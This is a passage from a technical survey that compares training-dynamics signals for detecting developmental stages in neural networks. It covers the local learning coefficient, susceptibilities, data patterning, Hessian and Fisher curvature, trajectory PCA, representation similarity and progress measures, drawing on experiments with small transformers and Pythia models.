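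$$\chi_C = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\ \Delta L\right].$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over the local posterior, the distribution that SGLD samples. The second equality holds because the new data multiply the probability of each setting $w$ by a factor proportional to $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(w)}$. This makes settings that do badly on the new data less probable. If those settings also tend to have a high $\phi_C$, the average of $\phi_C$ falls and the susceptibility is negative.

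Researchers can estimate the covariance from samples drawn with the original data, so they don't need to retrain the network or sample again for every shift. The new source can be a single token in its context. A negative susceptibility then means that changes that damage the component also tend to damage the prediction of that token, so the component probably helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this expression, and they use suppression for the opposite case, in which the component works against the token. Apart from a constant factor, the susceptibility approximates how fast the component's weight-refined LLC changes as the data shift.

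Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the same 16 heads, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They looked for the combinations of heads that accounted for most of the variation. In the first combination, all the heads responded alike, with opposite signs for the starts and ends of words. It explained 95 percent of the variation in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. The second combination separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in four independently trained models. A third seemed related to closing brackets, though less clearly.

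The method thus recovered a known circuit without being given its heads in advance. But the combination that revealed the circuit explained only 1.8 percent of the variation in the first layer and 0.4 percent in the second, so an analyst who kept only the dominant pattern would have discarded it. Baker and colleagues could recognize the circuit because earlier work had already identified the induction heads, and a small, unfamiliar structure would be easier to overlook.

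### Watching structure form

Susceptibilities can also show structure forming. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, which also found the space-counting structure, Wang and colleagues compared four checkpoints. Among tokens that continue a repeated pattern, the share of variation along the second combination rose from 2.3 percent at step 9,000 to 6.4 percent at step 17,500, as the induction circuit matured. Three other training runs developed similarly, although different heads took on the roles.

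A real reorganization may not have a single location for a search to find. The space-counting structure, for example, may involve many heads.

Evidence from larger models has so far been mainly about structure after training. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar values. The clusters reflect a token's function as well as its spelling. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication falls into different clusters from one that marks italics. About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related 70-million-parameter model. Sparse autoencoders are a separate tool that breaks a network's activations into recognizable parts.

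The clusters stayed coherent when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But a new search for clusters in the larger models found only 241 to 358, perhaps because sampling is harder there. Most of the patterns concern grammar, mathematics and code rather than anything like a value.

A susceptibility describes the posterior around a checkpoint, and this may not match what happens when training continues. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, notes that the framework does not test whether a response is reproducible across real continuations. Truong measured such responses directly in small transformers learning modular addition, by tripling the weight decay for 200 steps and comparing each run with an undisturbed copy. A checkpoint's response over 500 steps was highly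 reproducible. Fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and optimizer helped predict it within a run, but did not reliably help match checkpoints from different runs. Truong did not test susceptibilities, but the result gives reason to doubt that an alarm threshold tuned on one run will work on another.

### Choosing data to produce a change

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the method backwards. If $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change $dh$ in the data produces a change of about $d\mu = \chi\,dh$ in the measured properties of the network. Someone who wants a particular $d\mu$ can solve for the data instead:

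$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$, the pseudo-inverse, picks out the smallest change in the data that comes closest to the target. The calculation assumes small changes, and it assumes that gradient descent tends to find the solutions that the posterior favors. In principle, it could also help to choose data that would expose a hidden change in values.

In the first experiment, Wang and Murfet used the combination associated with the induction circuit to select tokens, then multiplied those tokens' weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four language models at each setting. At zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At higher settings they formed sooner, and models at the highest setting often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

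In the second experiment, small transformers learned to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, so a network could classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other, added similar examples to the data, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data. They then tested the networks on the omitted strings, which only the nesting algorithm classifies correctly.

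| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 31% |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.4% |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, and more for nesting | 50% |

The "almost nested" strings worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" strings also moved training in the intended direction, but the forecast of how each LLC would move, based on the susceptibilities, was wrong, possibly because the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. The gap between the two LLCs still shifted in favor of nesting, so the result fits the free energy account.

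*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores responses so that another model can learn from the scores. The reward model favored long, heavily formatted answers. Reweighting its 74,508 training comparisons raised accuracy from 42 to 57 percent on cases where the worse answer had the favored style, but lowered it from 88 to 74 percent where the better answer did. It also made the model much worse at preferring helpful answers to needless refusals. The researchers traced much of this decline to 2,112 comparisons in which the rejected response was a short refusal. Restoring the original weight of those comparisons reversed about two-thirds of the decline.

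This experiment was a practical success at a useful scale, but it provides little evidence about locating an internal change, because it measured losses on a benchmark rather than the behavior of components. It also used the same benchmark to set the target and measure the result. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, although the resulting weights also worked on models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family.

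### What intervention adds to correlation

Almost everything changes during a training run, so an LLC curve and a circuit can change together without either affecting the other. Patterning changes the training data and compares the result with runs on the original data. If the structure appears or fails to appear as predicted, the experiment shows that the selected data help to cause it.

The value of the susceptibilities depends on how well a simpler method would have worked. Anyone who knew about induction heads could have guessed that ignoring repeated patterns would prevent them from forming. The parentheses result is stronger evidence, because both algorithms give the same answer on every added string, so the labels don't distinguish between them. In the reward model, Wang and colleagues also tried reweighting by length alone. This overshot the target and hurt performance on a second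 benchmark far more than using the susceptibilities did, so the susceptibilities contained information beyond length.

None of these experiments shows that degeneracy itself drives development. New data change the LLC, but they also change every gradient the network receives, and either change could have caused the outcome.

The language models trained without the selected tokens may be the most useful product of this work for testing an alarm, because a known reorganization largely failed to happen in them. The studies of other small models lacked such a comparison. In the models trained without these tokens, the heads' susceptibilities to repeated patterns stayed about ten times smaller than in ordinary ones, so this signal was weak when the circuit was missing. Four such models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the same procedure could produce more.

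## Choosing between the coefficient and other signals

Estimating the LLC takes a lot of computation, and in small models it missed some reorganizations that researchers could see in other ways. A developer could instead track the curvature of the loss, the path of the network's outputs, the geometry of its activations, or a score designed for one mechanism. Most of these signals take much less computation.

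Hoogland and colleagues expect an LLC estimate to need between 100 and 10,000 sampling steps per checkpoint, regardless of model size, and each step takes about as much compute as a training step. Spacing the checkpoints logarithmically reduces the total compute. For example, if each checkpoint comes 10 percent later than the one before, about 97 checkpoints cover a run from step 100 to step 1,000,000. At 4,000 sampling steps each, the estimates would add about 39 percent to the training compute. But the last two checkpoints would be about 90,000 steps apart, which limits an alarm's lead time.

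### Curvature

The Hessian's eigenvalues, together called its spectrum, give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

The Hessian has about 2.7 billion entries for the small regression model and about 9 trillion for the two-layer language model, but software can multiply it by a vector without writing it out. If every entry of a vector $v$ is randomly 1 or −1, the average value of $v^\top H v$ equals the trace, and repeatedly multiplying a vector by $H$ finds the largest eigenvalue. A hundred such products take as much computation as a few hundred gradient calculations, whereas each LLC estimate for the regression model took 50,000 sampling steps. The same products also give an approximate spectrum,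 although its resolution is poor near zero, where the degenerate directions are.

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues through the regression model's training. At the start of LR2, the curvature and the LLC rose together. The curvature began to fall at around step 20,000, while the LLC kept rising until step 40,000. Both then fell until around step 120,000, when the curvature began to rise again while the LLC kept falling. The researchers found that only one of the four stage boundaries was visible in the Hessian. They attribute this to the largest eigenvalues, which dominate both measures and obscure finer changes in degeneracy. The loss curve did better than the Hessian, because it clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000.

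This comparison favors the LLC because it treats the LLC's own boundaries as the correct answers. The curvature's turn near step 20,000 isn't close to any LLC boundary, but it came shortly before step 23,000, when the model stopped gaining more benefit from the later examples in a sequence. The plateau procedure had placed that change within LR2. A single coincidence in one model is weak evidence, but the Hessian may have reflected a real development that the LLC boundaries missed.

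Curvature can also change when nothing reorganizes. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the correct product is 1, so that the loss is $(ab-1)^2$. At $a=b=1$ the trace is 4. At $a=10$ and $b=0.1$ the network computes the same function, but the trace is about 200. The LLC is 1/2 at both points. A slow drift in the relative size of two layers could therefore set off a curvature alarm. Away from a minimum, negative eigenvalues can also cancel positive ones in the trace.

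The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, also affects curvature. Along a direction with curvature $h$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$ at each step, so the steps overshoot by more and more once $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that when networks train on the whole dataset at every step, the largest eigenvalue typically rises to about this limit and then stays near it. Curvature does mark a phase of training in this case, but the limit depends on the learning rate, so a developer who lowered the learning rate partway through a run might see the curvature rise for that reason alone.

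The Fisher information matrix, $F$, describes how the model's predictions, rather than its loss, respond to changes in its parameters. If the parameters move by a small amount $\delta$, the predictions change by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ nats. The eigenvalues of $F$ are never negative. A developer can estimate its trace using only ordinary gradients, by sampling outputs from the model and averaging the squared length of the gradient of each output's log-probability.

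However, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the log-loss wherever the model's predictions match the true probabilities exactly, so it shares the Hessian's main weaknesses, such as failing to distinguish between kinds of degenerate direction. In the example with $ab=1$, the Fisher trace also grows by a factor of 50, although the function does not change.

### Trajectory principal components

In the first version of their study, Hoogland and colleagues used a second method alongside the LLC. They called it essential dynamics, after a technique for studying the motion of proteins, and it works as follows:

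1. At each checkpoint, the researchers record the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which gives one long list of numbers per checkpoint.
2. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions in which these lists vary most over training.
3. The researchers smooth the network's path along the top three directions and plot it two directions at a time.
4. They look for places where the path bends as though it were circling a fixed point, or comes to a sharp cusp.

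If such a feature appears at the same step in every plot, with consistent coordinates, the researchers call the point a form. They suggest that a form may represent a heuristic, a strategy that is easy to learn but not the best one. The network approaches the heuristic, reaches its closest point, and then moves away as it continues to learn other things.

The language model had forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The regression model had forms at steps 2,500, 34,500 and 106,100, which the researchers matched to the boundaries at 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000. A fourth, at step 168,900, fell in the middle of LR4 and may mark a substage. The forms supported five of the eight boundaries, some loosely.

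The method has two advantages over the LLC. It needs only the network's outputs, with no sampling around each checkpoint. Researchers can also inspect what a form describes, which they cannot do with an LLC plateau. In the language model, the first form concerned the start of new words and the second concerned repeated patterns.

The difficulty is that meaningless motion produces similar pictures. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analyzed a random walk, in which every step is pure noise. They proved that when the walk has many steps and far more dimensions than steps, its position along the $k$th principal component at step $t$ of $n$ is proportional to

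$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

and that this component accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first component therefore moves smoothly from one extreme to the other, while the second goes out and comes back. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the plot of the second component against the first is a parabola, with a turning point exactly halfway through the walk. Nothing happened at that point.

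A random walk also concentrates its variance in a few components about as strongly as the two trained models did:

| Component | Random walk | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 56% | 65% |
| Second | 15% | 15% | 8% |
| Third | 7% | 7% | 5% |

The language model's shares of the variance are almost the same as those of a random walk, so a plot that captures most of the variance is no evidence that training follows a simple path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined a linear image classifier and ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, and found that their variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

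The two researchers extended the analysis to a random walk inside a bowl, which is closer to real training. The walk first behaves as if the bowl were absent. Once it is far enough out for the pull toward the center to balance the noise, it wanders at a nearly constant distance and, in high dimensions, never returns to the center. If each step removes 1 percent of the distance to the center and adds noise of length 1, that distance is about 7. The path changes character there even though the bowl and the noise stay the same, so an observer could easily mistake the change for a new stage of development.

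Shinn (2023) found the same wave-like patterns in other random processes. In their commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn neuroscientists that these methods pick out particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

Hoogland and colleagues treated such curves as the null hypothesis, so a turning point alone did not count as evidence. Their definition of a form helps because it excludes the halfway point of an ideal random walk, where the plot of the third component against the first is straight. They also plotted each component against time and found the wave-like pattern only in parts of the two runs. Checkpoint spacing can also create false features. Olsson and colleagues had seen a sharp corner in a similar plot, but more checkpoints showed that it was a smooth bend.

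In the later version of the study, Hoogland and colleagues divide training using the LLC alone. They cite the random-walk result when discussing how hard it is to study loss landscapes with dimensionality reduction.

To study how networks switch from a general strategy to memorized rules, Carroll and colleagues again used principal component analysis, this time to compare many networks. They recorded each network's 16 predictions on each of 512 sequences, all generated by one rule that was in every training set, and analyzed all the checkpoints of all the networks together. The first two components explained only 27.5 percent of the variance, but the second was correlated with the difference between the general and the memorized strategy, even though the analysis included neither strategy's predictions.

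In this shared plot, the paths of networks with intermediate numbers of rules bent toward the general strategy on their way to memorizing. The bend grew with the number of rules until the networks stopped memorizing. The LLC had been least informative about these larger sets, so the principal components were more informative here. Random motion is unlikely to explain the bend, since separate random walks would not be expected to bend toward the same independently calculated point.

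This method would be hard to use in an alarm as it stands. Carroll and colleagues had many related runs, while the developer of a large model may have only one. They could interpret the second component because they had exact formulas for both strategies. The components also depend on every checkpoint in the analysis, so a plot made halfway through training can look quite different from one made at the end.

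### The geometry of activations

Representation similarity compares what two checkpoints compute internally on the same inputs. A common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of a layer at the two checkpoints, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert},$$

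where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. The calculation is cheap because it needs only one pass of the inputs through each checkpoint.

The score gives most weight to the features that vary most, so it could easily miss a small new circuit. Suppose two uncorrelated features account for 99 percent and 1 percent of a layer's variance. If the network replaces the smaller one with an entirely new feature, the score falls only to 0.9999.

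The score can also give false alarms. If the two features start with equal variance and the network enlarges one until the variance is split 99 to 1, the score falls to 0.71. But the next layer may shrink that feature by the same factor, leaving the network's outputs unchanged.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of activations locally. One estimator uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbors. Let $r$ be the larger distance divided by the smaller. If the points are spread fairly evenly in $d$ dimensions, the average of $\log r$ is $1/d$, so an average of 0.1 indicates 10 dimensions. Uneven spacing or noise in the activations can distort the estimate.

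*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), by Angelica Chen and colleagues, applied measures of this kind to a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words. The model's complexity spiked when it formed syntactic attention, in which attention heads link grammatically related words. This is encouraging because measuring complexity requires no knowledge of grammar. But the loss also dropped sharply as the structure formed, so the ordinary loss curve would have drawn attention to the same period.

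A flat loss curve is a harder test. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained mainly shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks where performance stays flat for a long time and then improves suddenly. During the plateau, the models often learned part of the solution, but their outputs tended to be repetitive. Their activations for different tokens also became nearly parallel, meaning they represented different tokens in almost the same way.

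A developer can easily measure this collapse by averaging the similarity between pairs of tokens at one checkpoint. The average would show that a model is in this kind of plateau, but not when the plateau will end. The attention patterns are more useful for that, because they were already improving before the loss fell. When Gopalani and Hu intervened directly on attention, the length of the plateau changed significantly, which is good evidence that slow learning of attention was holding the models back. They also found the repetition and the collapse early in the pretraining of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

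### Progress measures

To follow the hidden improvement in attention, a developer has to know which attention pattern solves the task. A score based on that knowledge is called a progress measure. The comparison with bigram frequencies that Hoogland and colleagues used for LM1 is a simple example, and it takes little more effort than an ordinary test.

A good progress measure also separates a specific skill from general improvement. For common n-grams, the researchers divided the model's average loss at the same position in ordinary text by its loss on the last token of the n-gram. If the model only became better at using context in general, both losses would fall and the ratio would stay about the same. During LM2, the ratio for sequences of three and four tokens rose to several times its starting value.

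Progress measures can reveal gradual progress that the loss does not show, and they may give early warning. Hoogland and colleagues cite Barak and colleagues (2022), who identified such a measure in a special setting where the loss and error rate showed no progress. When researchers understand the mechanism, a progress measure is probably the best signal available, because it takes little compute and a change in it has a clear meaning.

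Even on a well-understood task, a developer can choose the wrong measure. The regression model appeared to begin by always guessing zero, but zero was also the average of all the rules it could encounter, so its early predictions would look the same if it were following the average rule. Hoogland and colleagues also examined models trained on limited sets of rules, whose average was not exactly zero. The early predictions of these models were closer to those of the average rule than to zero. A developer who had tracked only the distance from zero would have slightly misunderstood what the models were learning.

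The larger weakness of a progress measure is that someone has to think of it first. Hoogland and colleagues argue that the LLC and essential dynamics can reveal that a stage exists before anyone knows what it contains. Researchers do not yet know which mechanism a progress measure should follow for a value-relevant change, so a general signal is still worth having.

### Which signals to run first

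| Signal | Cost per checkpoint | Prior knowledge needed | Sensitivity to degeneracy | Known artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | High: hundreds to tens of thousands of gradient steps | None | Direct, in theory | Depends on sampler settings; unreliable far from a minimum |
| Hessian trace and largest eigenvalue | Moderate: a few hundred gradient calculations | None | Weak | Changes with parameter scale and learning rate |
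| Hessian rank and full spectrum | High to prohibitive | None | Partial: finds flat directions but not how flat | Depends on the cutoff for calling an eigenvalue zero |
| Fisher information trace | Low to moderate: ordinary gradients | None | Weak | Changes with parameter scale |
| Trajectory principal components | Low: outputs on fixed inputs | None to compute, some to interpret | None directly | Random walks produce smooth curves and turning points |
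| Representation similarity | Low: activations on fixed inputs | None | None directly | Overlooks small features; reacts to harmless rescaling |
| Intrinsic dimension | Low: activations and distances | None | None directly | Sensitive to noise and uneven spacing |
| Progress measures | Usually low | A hypothesis about the mechanism | None directly | Can follow the wrong explanation; blind to anything unexpected |

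A developer should begin with separate test losses for different kinds of data, plus progress measures for any mechanism that researchers already understand. In several of the small models, a separate test loss would have revealed the change without any geometric measurement. Developers can run these tests at every checkpoint.

The developer can save outputs and activations from the same tests and use them to calculate principal components, representation similarity and intrinsic dimension with almost no extra work. A turning point in the principal components is worth checking against the same analysis of a simulated random walk with the same number and spacing of checkpoints. If the simulation produces a similar turn, the original turn is weak evidence of reorganization.

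The Hessian trace is a reasonable next addition. The developer should record the learning rate and the size of each layer's weights with it, so that it is easy to recognize when rescaled weights or a new learning rate caused a rise in curvature.

The LLC takes much more compute than the other signals, but it is worth using when the loss is nearly flat and the network may be becoming simpler, as happened during grokking and in the regression model's late collapse. Curvature is a poor substitute in these cases. It is better to estimate the LLC at a modest number of regularly spaced checkpoints throughout the run, and at more around any step where another signal moves, than to estimate it only after another signal has fired. Waiting would save compute, but the developer would miss every change that the other signals miss.

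## Detecting stages in models of a billion parameters and more

Almost all tests of the LLC as a stage detector have used networks with at most about 3 million parameters. To study larger models, researchers mostly use Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on the same text in the same order, for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. It released 154 checkpoints of each model: the untrained network, ten between steps 1 and 512, and one every 1,000 steps.

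With this spacing, a change that takes 200 steps looks much like one that takes 1,000. In Pythia, the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would run from about step 1,250 to step 2,500, and only one released checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls inside it.

### Compressibility as a check on the estimates

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues checked their estimates against something they could measure directly, how coarsely a model's weights can be rounded. In Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced levels and looked for the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats. They chose this threshold because the loss curves bend sharply near it. Other thresholds gave similar results.

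The volume law suggests why the two quantities should be related. Rounding $d$ weights to a grid with spacing $h$ confines the model to a small cell of volume about $h^d$. If the cell is to fit inside the region where the loss rises by at most $\epsilon$, its volume can't exceed that of the region, which is roughly $\epsilon^\lambda$. The number of bits needed per weight, $b = \log_2(1/h)$, is then at least about

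$$b^* = \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

At a fixed tolerance, a model with a higher LLC needs more bits. The argument is informal, because a cell with a small enough volume can still extend outside the region.

The measurements matched this expectation well. Over a range of checkpoints in each model, the critical number of levels rose linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98). Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits. They also used only checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, because the original training runs seemed unstable later. When they compressed the models by simplifying the weight matrices instead, a higher LLC again mostly meant a less compressible model, although the relationship flattened late in the training of the largest one. When they removed attention heads, the curves were too rugged for a comparison.

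This is good evidence that the estimates contain information about complexity, even at 6.9 billion parameters, but weaker evidence for the formula. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the reported line uses the number of levels. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range. The formula's absolute values are also far too low. With a tolerance of 0.5 and the LLC in the hundreds that Urdshals and colleagues found, it gives the largest model less than a millionth of a bit per weight. Most of the bits a real model needs must therefore come from terms that the formula leaves out, such as the constant that depends on curvature. The researchers list such low estimates among the method's unsolved problems.

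The check also provides little evidence about detecting stages. The LLC and the critical number of levels both rose during training, and any two steadily rising quantities would have shown some of the same agreement. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the critical number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. In the models with 160 million parameters or more, the LLC rose smoothly, so the plateau procedure would find few plateaus to mark. The measurements also start at step 2,000, after most of the period in which induction heads probably formed.

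Compute was not the main obstacle. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a data-center chip. It used four chains of 100 steps, with 32 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 26 million tokens. At that rate, measuring all 154 checkpoints would process only about 1.3 percent as many tokens as training did. Sampling uses so few tokens because the chains are short and their batches are about one-thirtieth the size of the training batches.

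### A circuit followed through 154 checkpoints

A better test of detection starts from a mechanism that researchers have identified without using the loss landscape. Ji, Wang and Sun ran such a test on Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. The model has 144 components, made up of 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the blocks that process each position in the text separately. The task was to close nested brackets of four types, which requires tracking which brackets are still open.

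Ji and colleagues found the circuit by removing or replacing components and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. They assigned 26 components to five successive steps: encoding the tokens, updating a record of the open brackets, reading off which type to close next, translating that into a closing bracket, and shaping the final prediction. When they erased the part of the activations that held the record, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Erasing random parts of the same size left it at around 60 percent.

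They then measured the loss geometry of every component at every checkpoint. A network in mid-training is not at a minimum of the ordinary loss, so they replaced that loss with the difference between the altered model's predictions and the checkpoint's own. This difference is zero at the checkpoint and positive elsewhere, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. They also restricted their samples to changes that barely affected the predictions.

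Two of their measures come from the eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of a component's Fisher information matrix:

$$A = \frac12\sum_i \mu_i, \qquad q = \frac12\sum_i \frac{s\mu_i}{1+s\mu_i}.$$

The first is half the Fisher trace and measures the total steepness. The second counts constrained directions. A direction with an eigenvalue well above $1/s$ adds about 1/2, and one well below it adds almost nothing, so a larger $s$ includes flatter directions in the count. The LLC estimator would return this count if the loss were exactly quadratic. A third measure, the gain Fisher information, measures how much the predictions change when a component's output is made slightly stronger or weaker.

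The table compares changes in these measures between neighboring checkpoints with changes in causal effect, meaning how much the predictions change when a component is removed. The values are median rank correlations, adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

| Measure | With the component's own effect | With the model-wide median effect | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, 118 others |
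|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain Fisher information | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

A component's Fisher trace tracked that component's causal effect fairly well, but it tracked the median effect across the model almost as well. It would therefore help a developer notice that components in general were becoming more or less important, but would be much less useful for identifying which ones. The trace can also mislead about where a change happened. Late in training, it rose in most components. Ji and colleagues swapped groups of weights between checkpoints and found that the rise came from changes earlier in the network, while changes to the components' own weights would have lowered the trace.

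The count is more specific to each component, but it hardly followed the growing influence of the 26 circuit components, which is what an alarm would most need to detect. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained. In a simple case, suppose a component contributes $s\theta$ to the output, where $\theta$ is a parameter with a trained value of 1 and $s$ is now the strength of the component. With squared error, the loss is $\tfrac12 s^2(\theta-1)^2$, so the LLC is 1/2 whatever the strength. Removing the component raises the loss by $s^2/2$, so tripling its strength makes it matter nine times as much without changing the LLC. An LLC alarm could therefore miss a harmful computation that formed early and only later came to dominate the model's behavior.

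The gain Fisher information did far better, unsurprisingly, since it is a milder version of the same intervention. A developer could calculate it for every component with little compute, but like any such test, it only covers the inputs the developer chooses.

Backup mechanisms also caused the Fisher trace to miss the joint effect of the eight heads in the first layer. These heads can partly replace one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than the separate removals add up to. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

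These measurements also weaken the argument that the LLC is worth the extra computation because it captures degeneracy that curvature misses. Within the region where predictions were preserved, the fourth-power part of the loss accounted for only about 0.03 percent of the estimate at the finest setting where Ji and colleagues measured it. The number of constrained directions also did not settle at a definite value. It grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in $s$, so it depended on how fine the measurement was.

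The study covers one model, Pythia-1B, and one artificial task, which the model learned only in part. It chose the correct closing bracket 59.5 percent of the time, although most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal. At the final checkpoint, the ranking of components by an LLC estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of removing them, but the correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text. Because the model learned the task gradually, the experiment shows how well geometry follows slow causal change but does not test how well it detects a sudden reorganization.

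### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues also object to the standard estimator because the noise that SGLD adds to the weights accumulates from step to step. With a step size of 0.00001, 160 steps move a typical weight by about 0.04, roughly three times the typical size of a weight in Pythia-1B. At ordinary settings, the pull toward the checkpoint is far too weak to prevent this. The table shows their sampling results for several combinations of step size and localization strength $\gamma$.

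| Setting | Movement relative to weight size | Average loss on closing brackets, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint, no sampling | 0 | 1.38 |
| Very weak pull ($\gamma$ of 0.1 or less) | 4.8 | 10.56 |
| $\gamma = 100$, step size $10^{-5}$ | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| $\gamma = 100$, step size $10^{-4}$ | 6.9 | 3.42 |
| $\gamma = 10^6$, step size $10^{-7}$ | 0.08 | 1.41 |

With the very weak pull, the sampler destroyed the model. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,304 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. In the third row, the loss fell below the checkpoint's loss because the sampler in effect fine-tuned the model on the bracket data. At that step size, at least 21 of the 24 LLC estimates were negative.

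Ji and colleagues calculate that the pull can hold the weights within 5 percent of their typical size only if $\gamma$ is about 700,000. At that strength, the pull overwhelms the loss gradient, and the samples are just random noise around the checkpoint, drawn from the prior. For a quadratic loss, the average rise in loss under such noise is proportional to the Fisher trace, so the estimator measures curvature, which other methods can already measure with less compute.

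Weak localization could also make an LLC curve look meaningful when it is not. If the sampler damages every checkpoint until they all have about the same loss, the estimate is $n\beta$ times the difference between a constant and the checkpoint's original loss, so the LLC curve is just the loss curve turned upside down. In a full-model sweep with the very weak pull, the estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the loss across all checkpoints. From step 2,000 onwards, however, a constant damaged loss accounted for only 18 or 49 percent of the variation, depending on the version of the task.

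Urdshals and colleagues used settings that Ji and colleagues did not test: a sampler that adapts its step to each parameter, a $\gamma$ of 300 and an $n\beta$ of 30. But the resulting estimates imply that these samples also moved far from the checkpoint. With an $n\beta$ of 30, an estimate of 150 means that the loss rose by an average of 5 nats. If the samples had stayed within the 0.1-nat limit that Ji and colleagues imposed on changes in loss, no estimate could have exceeded 3.

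The earlier paper by Urdshals and colleagues contains the outline of a reply. It cites a theoretical result that the temperature sets the resolution, so a sampler with a low $n\beta$ measures a coarser version of the landscape. On this view, estimates made with fixed settings can still be compared across checkpoints of one model, even though they are not strictly the LLC. The compressibility results support this, since meaningless estimates would be unlikely to track rounding so closely within each model.

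Some of Ji and colleagues' results support it too. They trained a simple linear readout to recover, from the model's internal state, the distance to the last unclosed bracket. The readout improved over training, and the far-ranging SGLD estimates tracked that improvement with a correlation of 0.46 after adjustments, while none of the local measures tracked it. But the correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02. The coarse estimator may therefore track slow development but give almost no information about when a particular change happens, and an alarm needs that information.

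### Other signals on public checkpoints

Researchers have measured susceptibilities in larger models, but have not yet used them to detect stages. Gordon and colleagues measured them in finished Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their theory predicts that a model's response to a pattern is close to zero before it has learned the pattern and grows as the relevant structure forms. Susceptibilities would therefore be a natural signal to follow across checkpoints, but the evidence for such growth comes from a model with 3 million parameters. Wang and colleagues likewise measured susceptibilities at a single trained checkpoint of the 9-billion-parameter reward model. Repeating that measurement at 20 checkpoints would take about 40,000 hours on B200 chips.

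Activations are easier to track. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) measured the residual stream, the running internal state that each layer reads and adds to, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. One summary measure of this state dropped sharply early in training, recovered, and fell again late. A whole-model signal can therefore change direction more than once in a model of this size. So few checkpoints locate the turning points only roughly, and the paper does not link each one to a particular circuit.

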